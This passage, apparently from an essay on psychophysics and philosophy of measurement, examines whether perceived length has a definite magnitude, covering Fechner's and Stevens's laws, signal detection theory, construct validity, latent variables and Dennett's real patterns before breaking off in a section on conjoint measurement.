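The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed a possible origin for such a disposition, an explanation that The New York Review of Books describes as attractive but not accepted by all psychologists. Gregory suggested that we unwittingly take the angles in a flat drawing to represent depth. Outspread fins resemble the far corner of a room, and folded fins the near corner of a building. If two edges span the same angle at the eye, the farther one must be longer, so we judge the line with outspread fins to be longer. We usually judge the sizes of objects correctly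 by this rule, but we misjudge the drawing when we apply it there. The error would be 10% if the fins made one line seem 10% farther away.

Someone who has measured the lines presents a harder problem. They judge the lines to be equal, and would bet on it, yet one still looks longer to them. Their report of how the lines look therefore cannot simply be their judgement of the lines. Le and colleagues told participants that they wanted to know how the participants' eyes had been tricked, which would be a strange request if the reports were only about the physical line.

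The best answer is probably that such people report what they would judge by sight alone. The report is then still about physical length, but it can differ from what the person believes. Titchener's distinction between describing the line and describing its look becomes a weaker one, between two judgements made on different evidence.

A dualist can still object to this account. A phone app that measures lines from photographs might overestimate those with outspread fins by 10%, even after someone had typed in the correct lengths. Most people would not conclude that the app has any experience of the lines. If there is more to the illusion for us than for the app, the account leaves something out by treating the illusion as only a disposition to misjudge. That supports the reality of the experience, but it doesn't show that the experience has an amount.

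The disposition itself also needs explaining. The fins alter what people say, where they set a slider and, when the lines are solid bars, how heavy the bars feel. It is more natural to suppose that one state inside the person helps to produce all three effects than that each has a separate disposition behind it, because then it would be a coincidence that all three changed together. Gregory's account already relies on a state of this kind, an estimate of distance that the person never reports and may not know they have made.

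## Why behaviour alone does not fix the inner scale

Suppose one state inside a person helps to produce matches, numerical estimates and felt weights. A short piece of algebra shows that we cannot use the person's responses alone, however many we collect, to find out how the amount of that state, S, grows as a line gets longer.

An experimenter observes only the combined rule R = g(f(L)). Let h be any strictly increasing function, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output, and let h⁻¹ be the function that undoes it. Now replace both links in the chain:

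f*(L) = h(f(L))

g*(S) = g(h⁻¹(S))

The response to a line of length L is now g(h⁻¹(h(f(L)))), which equals g(f(L)) because h⁻¹ undoes h. Every response therefore stays the same, even though the lines have new values of S.

Suppose someone calls lines of 100, 200 and 400 mm "100", "200" and "400". On one account, the inner magnitude S equals the physical length, and the person reports S directly. On the other, S is the natural logarithm of the length, and the person reports the exponential of S.

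| Line | S if S = L | Response if R = S | S if S = ln L | Response if R = e^S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 100 | 100 | 4.61 | 100 |
| 200 mm | 200 | 200 | 5.30 | 200 |
| 400 mm | 400 | 400 | 5.99 | 400 |

The account with S = L is a power law with an exponent of 1, and the account with S = ln L is Fechner's law. The longest line has four times the S of the shortest on the first account, but only 1.3 times on the second. Testing more lines would not show which account is right, because both predict the same response to every possible line.

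The two accounts also agree about which lines have the same S, so a Müller-Lyer match on one is a match on the other. They agree about order too, but only because we required h to be increasing. The algebra also works for functions that reverse the order, but we exclude those because we decided that a larger S should mean a longer-looking line.

An exponential response function can arise naturally if numbers have a felt size too, and people estimate a line by choosing the number whose felt size matches the line's perceived length. If perceived length is a ln L and the felt size of a number R is b ln R, then matching them gives the power law R = L^(a/b), although both inner quantities follow Fechner's law. The psychologist Michel Treisman argued along these lines in *Sensory scaling and the psychophysical law* (1964), and concluded that Stevens's results were as compatible with a logarithmic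 law of sensation as with a power law. Gösta Ekman asked in the title of a paper that year whether the power law is a special case of Fechner's. Matching lines to lights instead of numbers does not settle which law sensation follows, because two logarithmic sensations again give a power law between the physical values.

### Numbers and categories

Category rating, like Stevens's method, produces a scale from people's judgements. People sort stimuli into a fixed set of categories, such as 1 to 7, so that each step marks the same increase in sensation. If both methods measured S directly, they should give the same curve, but the curves usually differ.

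Marks (1974), in *On scales of sensation*, collected the exponents that experimenters had found for loudness. The median was 0.54 for methods that ask about ratios, such as magnitude estimation, and 0.27 for methods that ask about intervals, such as category rating. (These exponents relate loudness to sound pressure. Energy grows as the square of pressure, so 0.54 for pressure is equivalent to 0.27 for energy, close to Stevens's 0.3.) When the pressure rises tenfold, judged loudness grows by a factor of about 3.5 with ratio methods and about 1.9 with interval methods.

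One explanation is that S grows with the exponent 0.54, people's numbers follow S directly, and their categories follow its square root. Another is that S grows with the exponent 0.27, the categories follow S directly, and the numbers follow its square. Squaring S turns the second explanation into the first, so this is the same problem again. Adding a new kind of response also adds a new response function, which can be adjusted to offset the change in S.

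Stevens blamed the categories, because he thought that people asked about differences confuse how different two stimuli seem with how easily they can tell them apart. Marks proposed that both scales are valid but measure two things, the magnitude of a sensation and how dissimilar two sensations are. A listener may give three sounds the loudnesses 1, 2 and 3, yet deny that the two gaps seem equal, because the middle sound is more like the loud one than the quiet one. Marks's proposal accounts for both sets of results but requires a second inner quantity.

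In *Reconciling Fechner and Stevens*, Krueger (1989) argued instead that people stretch the number scale when they make magnitude estimates, which roughly doubles the exponent. After correcting for this, he found that magnitude estimates generally agreed with category ratings, with the total number of just noticeable steps and with electrical recordings from the nervous system. His unified law keeps Fechner's idea that each noticeable step adds the same amount to S, at least within one sense and one set of conditions, but drops Weber's law. The sum of the steps can then follow a power law, with an exponent between Fechner's and Stevens's.

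If people stretched numbers this much for lines as well, the corrected exponent for length would be about 0.5, and a 400 mm line would look only twice as long as a 100 mm one.

Some evidence supports a link between noticeable steps and magnitude. Ross describes Ward's finding that senses with higher exponents also tend to have smaller Weber fractions. But Ross doubts that any unified law could cover all the known cases, since weight illusions can make discrimination worse whether an object feels too heavy or too light. Krueger could answer that each condition has its own step size, but the law becomes less unified as more conditions need one.

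### Separating the input from the output

Krueger's correction requires knowing how people use numbers. Fred Attneave suggested in 1962 that the felt size of a number grows as roughly the 0.4 power of its value. To express a doubling of S, a person would have to multiply their number by about 5.7. The resulting model has two stages, with one power function from stimulus to sensation and another from sensation to number.

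Curtis, Attneave and Harrington, in *A test of a two-stage model of magnitude judgment* (1968), looked for a way to measure the two stages separately. Suppose a weight W produces the sensation W^k, and a sensation S produces the number S^m. The number for a single weight is then W^(km), so ordinary magnitude estimates reveal only the product of k and m. If people judge the *difference* between two weights, however, the number should be

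(W₂^k − W₁^k)^m

because they subtract the sensations before choosing a number. Now k and m have separate effects. Take weights of 100, 400 and 900 grams. With k = 1 and m = 0.5, the numbers for the single weights are 10, 20 and 30, and with k = 0.5 and m = 1 they are also 10, 20 and 30. But the first pair of exponents gives 17.3 for the difference between the lighter two and 22.4 for the difference between the heavier two, while the other pair gives 10 for both.

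Ten students lifted weights of 10 to 310 grams by pulling on tabs attached to nylon lines, with the weights hidden under a board. They estimated the difference for each of the 28 possible pairs, and later the heaviness of each weight alone. The difference judgements gave average exponents of 0.645 for k and 1.141 for m. Their product is 0.736, very close to the 0.746 from the students' judgements of single weights.

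Curtis and colleagues also estimated each student's m in two ways, once from the difference judgements and once by dividing the exponent for single weights by k. The two estimates correlated at 0.96 across students. Part of that agreement may come from the fitting, because k came from the same fit as the first estimate of m, and a fit that made k too low would tend to make both estimates of m too high. Still, the students differed only about half as much in k as in their exponents for single weights, as one would expect if people have similar sensations but use numbers differently.

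These results are hard to reconcile with either Attneave's figure, which implies an m of 2.5, or Krueger's explanation of the doubled exponents, which needs an m of about 2. *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1980) reports that ten experiments by Curtis, Rule and their colleagues gave values from 1.1 to 2.1, with an average of 1.47. How people use numbers also depends on the instructions. When people compared the darkness of grey papers, with 100 meaning "equal", their largest average answer was 531 if the examples ran up to 400 and 735 if they ran up to 800. No single correction for how people use numbers is likely to work for every experiment.

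A deeper difficulty is that the method assumes people subtract. If S′ = e^S, then S₂ − S₁ = ln(S′₂/S′₁). People would therefore make exactly the same difference judgements whether they subtracted values of S or took ratios of S′ and responded to the logarithm of the ratio.

Warren Torgerson had seen this problem in 1961. He suspected that people make only one kind of comparison between two stimuli, whether an experimenter asks for a ratio or a difference. If so, he wrote, choosing to describe that comparison as a ratio or as a difference is a "decision not a discovery".

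Birnbaum tested Torgerson's suspicion on nine experiments in which people had judged both ratios and differences. The two tasks should rank pairs differently. For example, 4/1 is greater than 7/3, but 4 − 1 is less than 7 − 3. Yet the rankings were nearly the same, whether people judged weights, tones, the likeableness of adjectives or how far east American cities lie. This suggests that people made the same comparison in both tasks.

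Birnbaum still thought it was possible to discover which comparison people make. People can also judge how many times greater one difference is than another, and for these judgements they seem to use both subtraction and ratios. The results are simple to describe if the basic comparison is subtraction. Keeping ratios as the basic comparison requires either a very complicated rule or different values of S for different tasks. Subtraction is therefore preferable only because it is simpler, since the complicated rule would give the same answers.

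Length may be an exception to the one-comparison pattern. Birnbaum notes that Parker, Schneider and Kanow concluded in 1975 that people use two different comparisons to judge ratios and differences of length. He suggests this may be because a visual length is already a difference between two points.

### What d′ measures

Perhaps the trouble comes from asking people for numbers at all. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s, uses simpler responses. It assumes that the same line produces a slightly different S each time a person looks at it, and that the person answers "long" whenever S passes some cut-off. Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory* that the theory separates how well people discriminate from their bias towards one answer.

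The measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average S for one stimulus and the average S for the other, divided by the standard deviation of S. Suppose an experimenter shows a person either a 100 mm or a 104 mm line on each trial, and the person answers "long" for 84% of the longer lines and 16% of the shorter ones. If S follows a bell curve, those percentages put the cut-off one standard deviation below the average for the longer line and one above the average for the shorter line, so d′ is 2. A more cautious person, with a higher cut-off, might say "long" for only 69% of the longer lines and 7% of the shorter ones, which still gives a d′ of about 2.

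This improves on raw answers because it removes one part of the response function. But d′ gives a distance in units of the variation in S, which nobody observes directly. If S = L, with a standard deviation of 2% of the length, then d′ is 4/2 = 2 for lines of 100 and 104 mm, and 16/8 = 2 for lines of 400 and 416 mm. If S = ln L, with a constant standard deviation of 0.02, d′ is 1.96 for both pairs. The small difference between 2 and 1.96 disappears if we take the logarithm of every momentary value of S and of the cut-off. Values that were above the cut-off stay above it, so the person gives the same answer on every trial.

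Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, put the point generally. Let D(L) be a person's measured sensitivity to small changes at length L. In their model,

D(L) = f′(L)/σ(L)

where f′(L) is how steeply the average S rises with length and σ(L) is the standard deviation of S. We can pick any smooth, steadily rising f and then set σ(L) = f′(L)/D(L), and the model will fit the measured sensitivity perfectly.

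To choose one f, Zhou and colleagues assume that people's average intensity ratings measure the average S. Weber's law is then compatible with a power law of any exponent, provided that the standard deviation of S grows in proportion to its average. They could fit both thresholds and ratings for sweetness, saltiness, visual contrast and two kinds of loudness by using a more flexible rule for the variation, based on how nerve cells behave. But they adjusted three numbers to fit each set of ratings, so the fit is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be. The assumption about ratings is also an assumption about g, so someone who thinks that ratings distort S can accept the same data and reject their f.

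### Two people who always agree

The two accounts in the table could also describe two people. Suppose that Nora has S = L and the response function R = S, while Omar has S = ln L and the response function R = e^S. Both give the same number for any given line. They also make the same Müller-Lyer matches and, with suitable variation in S, have the same d′.

If we ask whether a 400 mm line looks four times as long as a 100 mm one, both say yes, and Omar is being sincere. If he could notice that the ratio for him was only 1.3, he could tell us, and their behaviour would no longer match. So the difference between them must be one that neither can express in any way.

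Ludwig Wittgenstein described a similar situation in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Everyone has a box and calls whatever is in it a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might contain different things, or a thing that keeps changing, and some might be empty. Wittgenstein argued that if people still have a use for the word "beetle", its use does not depend on what is in the box.

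He argued against the idea that sensation words get their meaning by naming private objects, but he did not deny that people have sensations. Applied to perceived length, his argument suggests that "looks twice as long" means the same for Nora and Omar, because they learned it from the same public lines and use it in the same way. The argument goes further than the algebra, which gives Omar a definite S for every line and so has no counterpart to an empty box.

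Real people rarely match this closely, but two students in the weights experiment came fairly near on one task. Their exponents for single weights were 0.90 and 0.97, so their numbers grew at similar rates. Yet the two-stage model gave them sensory exponents of 0.48 and 0.76, because they judged differences between weights differently. Nora and Omar would agree on those judgements too.

A dualist can consistently say that Nora and Omar experience lengths differently even if nobody can discover that they do. This fits Fechner's view that nobody can compare two people's sensations. But the difference is hidden from Omar too. If his S and his response function both changed overnight to match Nora's, and his memories changed with them, he would notice nothing when he woke up. So the privacy of S doesn't give him the special knowledge of its amounts that it was supposed to.

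For a behaviourist, there is no difference between Nora and Omar, and the two columns of S are two ways of recording the same behaviour. This removes the problem, but it also rules out explanations that look reasonable. If two patients describe and react to their pain in exactly the same ways, the behaviourist has to say that their pain is equal, even if their nervous systems work quite differently. The behaviourist can report that the students differed more in their numbers than in k, but cannot say that this is because their sensations were more alike.

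Someone who accepts the quantity objection need not be a behaviourist to agree that Nora and Omar do not differ. If perceived lengths have only an order, then the numbers 100, 200 and 400 label the same experiences as 4.61, 5.30 and 5.99. The two accounts conflict only if S has definite differences or ratios.

A scientific realist takes S to be a real state that science can investigate, and so treats the two accounts as rival hypotheses and looks for evidence beyond the responses that fit both. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* argues that the same problem arises whenever scientists infer a quantity they cannot observe, as they did with temperature. Brain recordings might distinguish Nora from Omar, for example, if we knew which activity corresponded to S.

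Every such test needs a further assumption, which is a difficulty for the realist. Curtis and colleagues assumed that people subtract, and Zhou and colleagues assumed that ratings are faithful. Such assumptions can gain support if together they hold up across many experiments, but the realist has to accept that they may fail, or that the evidence may favour two inner quantities, as Marks believed, or none.

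## Theoretical constructs and useful fictions

Many psychologists want a position between dualism and behaviourism. They use perceived length, S, to organise or explain what people do, without claiming private knowledge of it. Several such positions exist, with quite different commitments.

### Resistance and electrons

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) noticed that psychologists were using the same words for two kinds of unobserved item. Their paper was about theories of learning, in which terms such as "habit strength" and "drive" linked what happened to an animal with what it did. They illustrated the difference with examples from electricity. A wire's resistance tells us only how much current will flow at a given voltage. Physicists take an electron to be a thing, however, and they say more about electrons than any list of measurements contains.

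In 1948, Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl proposed calling a term like resistance an intervening variable and a term like electron a hypothetical construct. We can define an intervening variable entirely in words for observable quantities, and calculate its value by grouping terms in an equation that fits the data. If the equation is right, so are the statements about the intervening variable. A hypothetical construct has "surplus meaning", a phrase they took from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Its description includes words that the data do not define, and it might not exist even if every equation holds.

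At a fixed temperature, the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume is constant. Physicists can derive this law from the hypothesis that a gas consists of small particles that bounce off the walls of the container, but they cannot derive the hypothesis from the law.

The learning theorist Clark Hull calculated habit strength by multiplying four terms that represented the number of rewards, their size, their delay and the timing of the signal. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted 15 equivalent ways to group these terms and name the groups. Asking whether one of the groups really exists amounts to asking whether the equation fits.

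Perceived length could be an item of either kind. Suppose that an experimenter tells people to call a plain 100 mm line 10, and that their numbers for other lines fit

R = kcL

where L is the physical length in millimetres, k is 0.1, and c is 1 for a plain line, 1.05 for a line with outspread fins and 0.955 for a line with folded fins. People then give the number 10.5 both to a 100 mm line with outspread fins and to a 110 mm line with folded fins. We could use the name "perceived length" for cL. We could also say that perceived length is just L, and that kc describes how fins affect people's choice of numbers. The equation is the same in both cases, so if S is an intervening variable, the choice is purely a matter of convenience.

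An intervening variable can still fail to fit the data. We can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits, the hydrogen it releases from water or the movement of a needle, and no definition could guarantee that these methods agree. Similarly, if someone matches both of the finned lines above to a plain 105 mm line, the finned lines should also match each other. If the person instead sets the folded-fin line to 120 mm to match the other finned line, a single S cannot summarise all these matches.

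As a hypothetical construct, S would be a state of the person that exists before the response and helps to cause it. This leads to predictions that go beyond the equation. For instance, an experimenter could flash a line briefly and ask for both a number and a match once it had gone. The state would presumably vary a little between flashes of the same line, so when people gave an unusually high number, they should also set an unusually long match. The equation for average responses does not imply that these errors go together. (The experimenter would have to make sure that people were not basing their second answer on their first.)

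MacCorquodale and Meehl thought that a hypothetical construct should be compatible with what other sciences know, and complained that theorists often turned intervening variables into hypothetical constructs without noticing. In psychoanalysis, "libido" may begin as a general name for sexual needs, but later it flows, gets dammed up and turns into anxiety, although the nervous system has no pipes that could carry such a fluid.

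Behaviourists can also mistake a description of behaviour for an explanation of it. According to *On the "Strength" of Behavior*, "response strength" often changes from a description into an explanation, although as a description it has no apparent advantage over "probability" or "rate". Similarly, if saying that a line's perceived length, S, is larger only means that people match the line to a longer one, then S cannot explain why they do so.

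### A network of tested relations

Meehl returned to the subject with the psychologist Lee Cronbach because a committee of the American Psychological Association was deciding what research should support a test before publication. An employer can check an aptitude test against how well people later do the job, but there is often nothing comparable for a test of anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how to support such a test without a standard to check it against.

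They imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their friends, and 0.55 with how badly a painful shock disrupts the students' thinking, but hardly at all with the students' career aims or social class. Anxiety explains this pattern better than ambition does.

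Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations. On their view, we say what a construct such as anxiety is by stating the laws in which it occurs, and we learn more about it by adding to those laws or making them more exact. A construct is acceptable only if some of its laws lead to predictions about things people can observe. Support for the construct is stronger when the successful predictions are more varied.

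Cronbach and Meehl's best example comes from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Psychologists had developed one of its scales using hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Other researchers then found high scores among professional actors, students who later dropped out of high school, and hunters who had carelessly shot someone. Cronbach and Meehl thought that any clinician who knew the questionnaire could have guessed these results from a rough theory of the trait. But they challenged readers to write a simple description of behaviour that covered both the hunters and the actors.

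A network can also lead psychologists to correct the standard they started with. They first valued Binet's intelligence scale because it tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 but three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement.

If the network has a single perceived length, its prediction of the felt weight of the bars with arrowheads seems to have failed. The measurements, the experiment or the network could be at fault. Cronbach and Meehl would require new data before accepting a network that replaces S with two estimates of size, because it might otherwise merely fit the peculiarities of one experiment.

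This is a reasonable standard for believing that S exists, but it is less helpful about the amounts of S, since we can rewrite the whole network in terms of the logarithm of S without changing its predictions. The networks in psychology were also very incomplete. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychologists would not know precisely what anxiety was until they had found all the laws involving it.

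### Something to be wrong about

Psychologists often use latent variable models to look for constructs. These statistical models explain people's answers by a quantity nobody observes. For example, people who think they would make a good military leader may also be more likely to say that they try to control others. If dominance fully explains this link, the two answers should be unrelated among people who are equally dominant.

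*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argued that using latent variable models makes sense only if one takes the latent variable, such as dominance, to be real. If the variable were only the score on a set of questions, as an operationist would say, then questions 1 and 2 would define one variable, and questions 2 and 3 would define another. Psychologists could not then ask whether all three questions measure the same thing, which is one of the main things they use the models to find out.

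The direction of causation in a model also affects whether a latent variable can be treated as a mere summary. Psychologists usually assume that the latent variable causes the answers, so that being dominant leads people to say yes to questions about dominance. Social scientists often treat socioeconomic status as a summary of income, education and neighbourhood, so that a pay rise raises someone's status rather than resulting from it. A researcher can use such a summary without supposing that status exists apart from the things it summarises. It is harder to see how a mere summary of people's answers could cause those answers.

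Borsboom and colleagues also appeal to the possibility of error. Suppose that John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test. The statistical theory allows for the possibility that Jane is more intelligent, and can give the probability of such a mistake. But the score can be mistaken only if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent.

A constructivist, who thinks that theorists make up the latent variable, could reply that calling a model true means only that it fits the data. Borsboom and colleagues respond with two models that fit equally well, one with a single latent variable and the other with two correlated ones. If "true" just means "fits", assuming that one model is true is the same as assuming that the other is. A researcher could then estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming there is only one. Borsboom and colleagues concede that constructivists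 might find a way around this.

The argument convincingly identifies what researchers assume when they use the models in the ordinary way, but it does not show that they are right to assume it. Borsboom and colleagues point out that coin tosses scored as right and wrong answers fit the Rasch model perfectly, though the results do not depend on any ability. They also note that a model with five continuous traits implies the same correlations as a model with six types of people. Correlations alone therefore cannot show whether people differ in degree or in kind, which is what the quantity objection is about.

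Borsboom and colleagues do not think that models of differences between people show what happens inside one person. Einstein's intelligence may explain why he scores higher than John, but such a model does not show that intelligence produced Einstein's answers. Height, in contrast, does affect what one person can do. If we give Einstein platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as a taller person.

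Perceived length resembles height more than intelligence in that an experimenter can study it in one person, without comparing that person with anyone else. For example, the experimenter can add fins to a line and see how the person's answers change.

### Speaking as if

People can also talk about S without believing in it. *Deconstructing, Reconstructing, Preserving Paul E Meehl's Legacy of Construct Validity* (Maher and Gottesman, 2005) discusses how the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and Hans Vaihinger influenced the idea that explanations of behaviour may use "useful fictions". Bentham thought that many legal and moral terms, such as "obligation", name fictitious entities. We can hardly do without these words, but we can replace a sentence that contains one with a sentence about real things. For example, "he has an obligation" means roughly that he is likely to suffer if he does not act.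 Similarly, "this line has a greater perceived length" could be short for a sentence about how people match it.

In *The Philosophy of "As If"* (1911), Vaihinger distinguished fictions from hypotheses. We propose a hypothesis in the hope that it is true and try to verify it, whereas we know that a fiction is false but keep it because it is useful. One of his examples of a fiction was the assumption in Adam Smith's economics that people act only out of self-interest. Fechner had similarly called mental intensity a mathematical fiction in 1851.

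A fictionalist about perceived length can set perceived length S equal to physical length L for one calculation and to ln L for another, whichever is easier. But if a single S predicts several kinds of response, it is hard to explain why the fiction works. MacCorquodale and Meehl suspected that even Hull had developed his ingenious hypotheses about hidden processes because he thought the processes might really occur, and that he probably had not meant them as mere shorthand.

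One can also stay neutral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, Bas van Fraassen holds that science aims at the truth only about what we can observe. Someone who accepts a theory in this way believes that it gets the observable facts right but need not believe the rest. Few philosophers have adopted the view, though it remains influential. *Expanding the Empirical Realm* objects that the view makes it hard to understand why scientists want to observe more things, since new observations could only reveal faults in theories that had seemed adequate.

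It is unclear what neutrality means for S. Nobody else can observe how long a line looks to you, but you may think you observe it yourself.

### Centres of gravity and lost socks

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended what he called a mild realism about beliefs. He compared them to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is a point, not one of its parts, and may lie in empty space, but it helps us predict whether the chair will tip over. One of his critics thought centres of gravity were obviously useful fictions, and another thought they were obviously real.

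A point can be well defined and still have no use in science. Dennett's example is his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. It is defined as precisely as a centre of gravity.

Dennett proposed that data contain a real pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item. His example was a set of printed frames, each with 900 black or white dots that formed five black bars, partly hidden by random errors. Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits if there are few errors, but with enough errors it takes at least as many.

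We can apply the same test to perceived length. Suppose someone compares 20 Müller-Lyer figures in all 190 pairs, saying each time which line looks longer. Listing the answers takes 190 bits. If the answers are consistent, we can put the figures in order and recover every answer from that order, which takes only 62 bits to specify. Each exception would add about 8 bits, so the order would still save space with up to about 15 exceptions.

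By this standard, the order of perceived lengths would be a real pattern. The amounts would also be real only if they shortened the description of other data, such as people's rankings of how different pairs of lines look. Even then, as Torgerson saw, differences on one scale would describe those data just as well as ratios on another.

Dennett accepted that the same data can contain two real patterns. He imagined Brown and Jones, who have different accounts of what Ella believes. Both predict her behaviour well in the long run and attribute their failures to noise, but their predictions sometimes differ. He thought there might be no further fact about which account describes her real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared such accounts to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which express the same temperatures in different numbers.

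The accounts of Nora and Omar fit neither comparison exactly. Unlike the accounts of Ella, they never predict different responses. But differences in S that are equal on one account can be unequal on the other, whereas temperature differences that are equal in Fahrenheit are also equal in Celsius.

Treating S as a real pattern lets psychologists take it seriously without first finding a corresponding part of the brain. This seems less satisfactory for pain, because a pain that made no difference to anything a person said or did would still hurt, even though it would not be a pattern in their behaviour.

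Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, argues that when people learn by updating their internal models of the world, they can be understood as extracting real patterns from what they sense. If that is right, something like S might be part of a description that both the psychologist and the person's own brain use, in which case it would be more like an electron than a centre of gravity.

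### Telling a cause from a good fiction

Successful prediction does not show that S is a real cause. An engineer who knows a new ship's centre of gravity can predict whether the ship will capsize, although the centre of gravity is not a part of the ship. Successful predictions of new data are still better evidence than a good fit to old data, because nobody could have adjusted the theory to fit the new data.

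Agreement between methods is also good evidence, but only if the methods are unrelated. Uher, Arnulf and Hanfstingl (2025), in *Critical debates on quantitative psychology and measurement*, describe work showing that language software can predict the statistical results of questionnaires fairly accurately without any human answers. Answers to two questions may therefore correlate simply because the questions mean similar things. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* makes the stronger claim that psychological research keeps rephrasing constructs as other constructs instead of investigating what underlies them. This is a serious worry about questionnaires, but it matters less for perceived length, because the similarity of two sentences cannot explain where someone sets a slider.

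Experiments that change the supposed cause can tell us more. Dennett thought that a predictive pattern has causal power if we can vary it and see the effects. His example was a restaurant window sign reading "Free Lunch". Its power to draw a crowd would differ between New York and Tokyo, and would depend more on what people take it to mean than on its colour or lettering. Centres of gravity meet this condition too, because lowering a car's centre of gravity makes it less likely to roll over. But we can lower it only by changing the car's parts or their positions, and those changes are enough to explain the result.

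A stricter test for S is whether it matters how the experimenter changes S. Suppose that adding fins to a solid bar makes it look 5% longer, and so does physically lengthening it. If the bar's felt weight depends only on its actual weight and S, both changes should make it feel lighter by the same amount.

The evidence so far is against a single S that affects both judgements. A small illusory change in length affected felt weight more than a much larger physical change in size did in an earlier study. The comparison is not decisive, because these were separate experiments.

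Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar check for coaching. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores on an intelligence test, the change in scores supports the test. If only the scores improve, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Likewise, if a new instruction changes the numbers people give to lines but not their matches or felt weights, it has probably changed the response function g and not S.

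### Disputes about constructs since 2020

Behaviourists still object to hypothetical constructs. One recent target was the internal clock, which some theories use to explain how animals time their responses. *Rules of Conduct for Behavior Analysts in the Presence of Hypothetical Constructs* (Machado, Guilhardi and colleagues, 2020) advised behaviourists to tolerate constructs that theorists propose for good reasons, to develop rival models of their own and to compare the two.

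The debate led to a more radical objection in 2021, that the idea of a hypothetical construct is unintelligible. Psychologists on both sides describe constructs as unobservable, and think this makes them importantly different from, say, a rat pressing a bar. But philosophers have long doubted that anyone can draw this distinction. In 1962 Grover Maxwell pointed out that there is a gradual series from looking through a window to looking through spectacles, binoculars and a powerful microscope. Calling a rat's future bar presses observable also doesn't help anyone predict them, so it is unclear what the word adds. If the distinction is untenable, the objection goes, psychologists should consider giving up talk of hypothetical constructs.

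The objection works against anyone who thinks that being unobservable is a special way of existing. It is less effective against MacCorquodale and Meehl, who said that a hypothetical construct need not be unobservable in principle and that it exists in the same ordinary sense as Singapore. We can restate their distinction without a fixed line between the observable and the unobservable. In the dispute about perceived length, everyone accepts the physical lengths and the responses, so we can ask whether a claim about S adds anything to the laws that connect them. In another dispute, people might accept different things.

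A simpler confusion comes from the word "construct". *Rhetoric of psychological measurement theory and practice* notes that psychologists use it both for concepts and for the things those concepts refer to. Psychologists have a concept of perceived length, but this does not show that perceived length exists, since they also have a concept of caloric, a heat fluid that does not exist. *Reflecting on philosophies of medical education science* adds that social scientists often regard constructs such as professionalism as social conventions, whereas physicists take dark matter to be real. A convention could settle what counts as professional behaviour, but perceived length is different, because a convention could not make one of two equal lines look longer.

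*Questioning Psychological Constructs* (2023) proposes keeping constructs but dropping the idea that each is a single, uniform thing. It contrasts this with two trends. Some researchers want sharper definitions and better measurements, while others do without underlying constructs. For example, some now study how the symptoms of depression affect each other, and use "depression" only as a label for the whole set. In the paper's proposal, a construct is more like an area than a point. Different tests sample different parts of the area, so we should not expect them to agree perfectly.

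The proposal that each test measures part of a broad area suits depression, whose symptoms are varied, better than it suits perceived length. If matching and numerical estimation each measured part of perceived length, a disagreement between them would be normal. Psychologists would then have less reason to find out whether it arose because people used numbers oddly or because there were two inner quantities. The proposal would be more useful if it also predicted which tests should disagree, and by how much.

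### When two methods disagree

The positions between dualism and behaviourism imply different reactions to the earlier example, in which the illusion was 10% when measured by matching and 15% when measured by numerical estimates.

| What S is | What to make of 10% and 15% | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intervening variable | One summary does not cover both tasks, so use two or change the equation | No discovery about the brain can refute it | It cannot explain the responses it summarises |
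| A hypothetical construct | Numbers or matches distort S, or there are two inner quantities | It can explain responses and suggest new experiments | It may not exist even if the equations fit |
| An item to stay neutral about | Find a theory that predicts both figures, without asking which is closer to S | It requires no belief about hidden states | It gives little reason to look for S itself |
| A useful fiction | Use whichever figure makes the work easier | The theorist can choose any convenient scale | It leaves the success of the fiction unexplained |
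| A real pattern | Treat the gap as noise, or look for a more detailed pattern | S can be real without matching a single part of the brain | Two patterns may conflict with no fact to decide between them |

A psychologist can consistently take different positions on different aspects of S. For example, they can hold that a real inner state makes one line look longer than another, but treat the ratios between that state's values as a fiction that simplifies the equations.

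## Tests of whether judgements have the structure of a quantity

Whether the ratios between values of S are fictions is partly an empirical question, because some patterns of comparison could not come from amounts of any size. Conjoint measurement tests whether people's judgements form such patterns. R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey set it out in 1964, and the economist Gérard Debreu had independently reached much the same theory in 1960.

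Norman Campbell wanted an operation that adds sensations as we add rods. Conjoint measurement instead needs two factors that jointly affect an attribute, and judgements about which combination of those factors has more of the attribute. It therefore offers the kind of test Michell wants before anyone treats a sensation as a quantity.

### Amounts from an order

In *Binaural Additivity of Loudness*, Levelt, Riemersma and Bunt (1972) explain the main condition with a small set of ranks. Suppose a listener hears a tone in each ear at the same time. Each tone can be soft, medium or loud, and the listener ranks the nine combinations from quietest (1) to loudest (9).

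| | Right ear soft | Right ear medium | Right ear loud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ear soft | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Left ear medium | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Left ear loud | 6 | 7 | 9 |

If each ear contributes a definite amount and the listener ranks the totals, then rank 3 being louder than rank 2 means that

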